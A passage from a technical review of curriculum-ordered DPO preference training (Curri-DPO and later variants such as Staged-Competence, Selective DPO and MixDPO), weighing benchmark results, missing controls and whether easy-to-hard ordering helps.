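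In the other, larger exception, the updates lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01 when log-probabilities determined the order, even though all three win rates rose. With GPT-4's ordering, the updates had raised the score from 6.94 to 7.43. Nothing in the method explains why changing the ordering should reverse the effect on MT-Bench, so noise is a plausible explanation. MT-Bench scores and win rates also don't always move together. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO barely changed a 7-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score, from 6.30 to 6.27, while raising its win rate on another chat test, AlpacaEval, from 73.9% to 85.1%.

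### Reversing the order

In their most direct test of easy-to-hard ordering, Pattnaik and colleagues trained Tulu-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, once in that order and once in reverse, from (R1, R2) to (R1, R4).

| Tulu-13B | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 7.05 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 69.4 |
| Hard to easy | 6.98 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| DPO on (R1, R4) | 7.00 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 68.1 |

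The usual easy-to-hard order did better on all four tests, but none of the differences is large compared with its sampling error. The gap is four questions out of 80 on Vicuna and about 12 out of 218 on WizardLM, or 5.5 points with a standard error of about 4.2. On the larger UltraFeedback test, the gap is 3.3 points, about one and a half standard errors. Together, the results weakly favor easy-to-hard order, but they come from one reported model for each order.

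The plain DPO baseline may not be a fair comparison. Its MT-Bench score of 7.00 and the SFT model's score of 6.70 match those Ivison and colleagues had published for their 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 models. They had trained their DPO model for three passes on a version of the full UltraFeedback dataset with one pair per prompt. If Pattnaik and colleagues reused those models or scores, the baseline differs from Curri-DPO in its training data as well as its method. This would not affect the comparison between the two orders.

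### More stages

Training on all six pairs, in six stages with more reference updates, produced a worse final model than training in three stages. Its MT-Bench score was 7.32, compared with 7.43 for the three-stage model, and its UltraFeedback win rate was 85.8%, compared with 87.9%. Both results had peaked after stage 4, at 7.46 and 87.6%. One possible reason is that each reference update lets the model move a little further from the SFT model.

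The MT-Bench score fell from 7.26 to 6.98 in stage 3, then rose to its peak of 7.46 in stage 4. That 0.48-point rise was larger than Curri-DPO's whole advantage over DPO on (R1, R4). In the three-stage version, the score rose from 7.06 to 7.14 to 7.43. Most of that gain came with the hardest pairs, whereas most of the gain on UltraFeedback came in stage 2, when the win rate rose from 77.2% to 86.4%.

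### The missing controls

These results favour reference updates as an explanation, but every version that updates the reference on rated pairs also uses some form of easy-to-hard order. Pattnaik and colleagues did not test whether the order matters, which would require keeping the three stages and the updates but assigning pairs to stages at random. If the scores stayed the same, the curriculum would be unnecessary.

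A similar test would use the (R1, R4) pairs in all three stages, still with reference updates, to show whether the method needs the other pairs. SPIN is the closest baseline to this test because it also trains in rounds with a new reference model each time and keeps R1 as the chosen response. Its third round scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.43 for Curri-DPO. But SPIN's rejected responses come from the model itself, so the two methods differ in their data as well as its order.

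Pattnaik and colleagues also don't report runs with smaller values of $\beta$. Such runs would show how much of the 0.49-point gain on MT-Bench comes simply from letting the trained model move further from the SFT model.

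## Have later studies confirmed that easy-to-hard order helps?

Later studies have only partly confirmed that easy-to-hard order helps. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models usually did somewhat better when they trained on easier pairs first. But the effect was modest where order was the only difference, and one team attributed most of the benefit to leaving hard pairs out. None of these studies repeats Curri-DPO's three stages with only the order changed.

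Some researchers have used easy-to-hard order without isolating its effect. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, trained a model to answer hotel reviews. Each training pair contrasts a manager's real reply with a less suitable one written by GPT-4, and training runs from the pairs with the largest contrast to those with the smallest. The model had a win rate of 71.8% in human assessments, but ordering is one of the method's four parts, so that figure doesn't show how much the ordering contributed.

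### Prompt difficulty as a second axis

The closest follow-up is 2D-Curri-DPO, which Li and Zhang built on the pairs that Pattnaik and colleagues released. Li and Zhang object that a rating gap measures how much two responses differ but not how hard the prompt is. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, is far harder than a simple equation, but prompts about either could have response pairs with a wide gap.

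To measure what they call prompt complexity, they have the SFT model write ten responses to each prompt. A separate language model then computes each response's perplexity (PPL), which is higher the less probable the model finds the text. Prompt complexity (PC) is the standard deviation of the ten values:

$$\text{PC}(x) = \operatorname{StdDev}_{i=1,\dots,10}\ \text{PPL}\big(y^{(i)} \mid x\big)$$

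The idea is that a model's output varies more when a task is difficult for it. However, the measure could make an easy task look difficult, since a request for a poem may produce ten very different texts without being hard.

Li and Zhang divide the data into thirds by prompt complexity and into thirds by rating gap, which gives a grid of nine cells. Each cell is one stage of training. Because the thirds cover the whole dataset, this version compares gaps across prompts, which the original does not. These are the MT-Bench scores for Zephyr-7B:

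| Training | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Curri-DPO rerun, adaptive reference updates | 7.45 |
| Nine stages, both axes together, wider gap first in ties | 7.71 |
| Nine stages, both axes together, simpler prompt first in ties | 7.68 |
| Nine stages, all simple prompts first | 7.55 |
| Nine stages, all wide gaps first | 7.52 |
| Best order, reference update after every stage | 7.62 |
| Best order, fixed SFT reference | 7.40 |

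The four nine-stage runs with adaptive updates differ only in the order of the cells. Their scores span 0.19 points, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 across three training seeds, so the order seems to matter. But all four orders start with easy cells and end with hard ones, so these runs don't test whether a hard-to-easy or random order would do worse.

Keeping the reference model fixed lowers the score by 0.31 points, slightly more than the 0.26 points that adding prompt complexity gains over the Curri-DPO rerun. This supports the original finding that updating the reference model helps, although the test used the nine-stage method rather than Curri-DPO itself.

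There are several reasons to treat these results with caution:

- **The baselines don't match the original.** For DPO on (R1, R4), Li and Zhang list win rates of 83.5% on Vicuna and 78.4% on WizardLM, where Pattnaik and colleagues published 93.2% and 83.4%. The MT-Bench and UltraFeedback figures are identical to the published ones, which suggests that they copied at least part of the row. The discrepancy matters because their best model's 92.1% on Vicuna beats the lower baseline by 8.6 points but loses to the published one by 1.1.
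- **They describe prompt complexity in two ways.** The method section defines the single-model measure above, while the experimental section says that they used a "Multi-Model Quality Consensus method".
- **One set of scores may not be measured.** Li and Zhang call their reasoning scores for the different orders "hypothesized", yet print them with error margins. The best variant has a reasoning score of 7.25 in one table and 7.30 in another.

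### Order in safety training

Kumar and colleagues test the effect of order more cleanly, though they measure difficulty differently and have a different goal. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests, including unfamiliar ones. They started with versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in safety training other developers had removed. They filtered two public datasets down to 10,931 pairs, each with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

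These data have no lists of four ranked responses, so Kumar and colleagues score difficulty across the whole dataset. The untrained model first answers each prompt. A small encoder then turns this answer $\hat{y}$, the safe response $y^+$ and the unsafe response $y^-$ into vectors $e$, and the score compares their similarity:

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

A high score means the model's own answer already resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one, so the pair counts as easy. Their version of Curri-DPO splits the ranked pairs into three buckets, trains on them in turn with reference model updates, and shuffles the pairs within each bucket. It therefore tests the staged training, but not the rating gap or the use of several pairs per prompt.

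Their own method, Staged-Competence, also uses three buckets and reference updates, but it introduces the pairs within each bucket gradually. At step $t$ of $T$, training draws only from the easiest fraction $c(t)$ of the bucket:

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}, \qquad c_0 = 0.01$$

A quarter of the way through a stage, about half of its pairs are available. Halfway through, about 71% are.

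The table averages results over the three models and three training seeds. Harmful responses are measured on three safety benchmarks whose prompts differ from the training data. Attack success is averaged over two techniques for getting around a model's refusals. The last column shows how often the model assigns a higher probability to the safe response in a held-out pair than to the unsafe one.

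| Method | Reference updates | Harmful responses (%) | Attack success (%) | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | No | 23.5 | 34.6 | 86.2 |
| Sequential, easy to hard | No | 19.3 | 29.9 | 86.3 |
| Gradual sampling, one stage | No | 13.9 | 23.9 | 86.2 |
| Curri-DPO | Yes | 19.1 | 27.2 | 88.1 |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | 9.9 | 15.7 | 88.0 |

Sequential training differs from plain DPO only in order, and it produced fewer harmful responses on all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with an average reduction of 4.2 points. On Qwen3-8B, though, the differences were smaller than the variation between plain DPO training runs. Overall, the results are good evidence that easy-to-hard order can help, at least with this difficulty score and for safety.

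Curri-DPO produced harmful responses about as often as sequential training (19.1% against 19.3%). It did worse on LLaMA-3-8B, better on Yi-1.5-9B and about the same on Qwen3-8B. So the stages and reference updates, which seemed to produce most of the original gain, added almost no safety benefit beyond that of ordering here. They did raise accuracy on held-out pairs by about two points, whereas ordering alone left it unchanged. Reference updates may help a model fit the kind of preferences it trains on without making it much safer on unfamiliar prompts.

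Gradual sampling accounts for a larger improvement than either, but it changes how often each pair appears as well as the order. If draws from the available pairs are uniform, a pair at difficulty rank $d$, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, appears about $2(1-d)$ times as often as it would in plain DPO. The easiest pairs appear twice as often, and the hardest almost never appear. Some of the benefit could therefore come from training on fewer hard pairs, and some from continuing to train on easy pairs, which sequential training and Curri-DPO stop using.

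Staged-Competence also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with plain DPO. The models still refused almost no harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini judged the safety results and agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200 responses.

### Should a model train on the hardest pairs at all?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain the success of curricula differently in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model, and that a curriculum appears to help mainly because it delays the harm from training on them.

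They measure difficulty by splitting the dataset in half, training a model on each half with DPO, and computing each model's loss on the half it has not seen. They repeat this for three random splits, and the pairs with a high average loss count as hard. Different models learned held-out examples in much the same order, even when their training data and random seeds differed, so the ranking is not just noise.

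Gao and colleagues compared three ways of training: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets. The sorted runs did about as well as training on shuffled easy pairs until they reached the hard pairs, and then their performance declined. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from excluding hard pairs, not from the ordering.

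This is the clearest negative result on order, although it concerns a fixed reference model and order among the easier pairs. Gao and colleagues also note that Pattnaik and colleagues' positive result involved other changes, including multiple pairs and updates to the reference model. They cite a 2024 study by Kim and Lee that found no clear benefit from sorting preference data by prompt length or by the model's attention scores. Neither sorting method measures how hard it is to tell two responses apart, so the study provides little evidence about sorting by rating gap.

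Mislabeled pairs don't seem to be the main cause of the decline. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, performance still fell. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into each batch didn't prevent the decline either. They ran these checks on one model, Mistral-7B, using the smaller and cleaner of the two datasets.

Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, still in easy-to-hard order. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, it raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5% with plain DPO to 28.9%. With a correction for answer length, the rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1%. But the discarded hard pairs contained much of the mathematics, and Mistral's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 30.4% with plain DPO to 14.5%, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format.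 Keeping 60% of the pairs brought accuracy back to 28.6%.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* starts from a similar observation but reaches a different conclusion. It split UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. AlpacaEval 2 results worsened steadily as the gaps narrowed.

It attributes this to likelihood displacement, in which training makes both the chosen and the rejected response less probable. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between their changes in log-probability. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 5. The margin is then 3, the same as if the chosen response had risen by 1.5 and the rejected one had fallen by 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.554 in both cases. Yet in the first case the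 chosen response keeps only 14% of its original probability, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody rated. The risk is greatest when the two responses are similar, since making one less probable tends to make the other less probable too.

The proposed remedy, MixDPO, keeps these pairs but changes their loss. It first runs DPO on the pairs with wider gaps, sorted from easy to hard. It then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. This loss ignores the rejected response, so training can't lower the chosen response's probability in exchange for a wider margin between the two.

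On LLaMA-3-8B, MixDPO achieved a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO. The uncorrected rates were 36.7%, 16.8% and 30.4%, respectively, so correcting for answer length removed Selective DPO's advantage over plain DPO in this test. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below plain DPO's 20.4%.

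*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also reports that DPO on sorted pairs beat DPO in random order on AlpacaEval 2. This supports ordering, but another team trained and released the plain DPO model in the paper's main results. If that model was also the random-order baseline, the two runs may differ in training settings as well as order.

### What this implies for the (R1, R2) stage

Both studies cast doubt on Curri-DPO's last stage, which applies the ordinary DPO loss to the pairs with the narrowest gaps. Pattnaik and colleagues' single-pair results also cast doubt on it, since (R1, R2) was the worst pair to train on alone. But this stage raised the MT-Bench score from 7.14 to 7.43 in their three-stage run.

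The findings may be compatible, because the score gap varies between prompts. If GPT-4 scored a prompt's best two responses 9 and 6, the last stage contains a pair that MixDPO would treat as easy. Updating the reference model may also help, because it prevents pairs that earlier stages pushed in the wrong direction from dominating the last stage.

The MixDPO experiments also suggest that only the very closest pairs need different treatment. Raising the gap threshold for supervised training from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 cut the rate to 3.8%. Many of the pairs below 0.5 are probably ties. After DPO on 2,000 tied pairs, LLaMA-3-8B scored below its SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, although Mistral-7B scored above its own. Curri-DPO has no rule for ties, so removing them from the (R1, R2) stage would be a simple improvement to test.

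The value of the last stage may also depend on model size. When Gao and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on sorted pairs, the 3-billion-parameter model performed best after the easiest 64% of the data and the 14-billion-parameter model after the easiest 81%. Their ranking would match Curri-DPO's stages only loosely, but if it did match, the smaller model should stop at about the end of stage 2 and the larger one a little less than halfway through stage 3.
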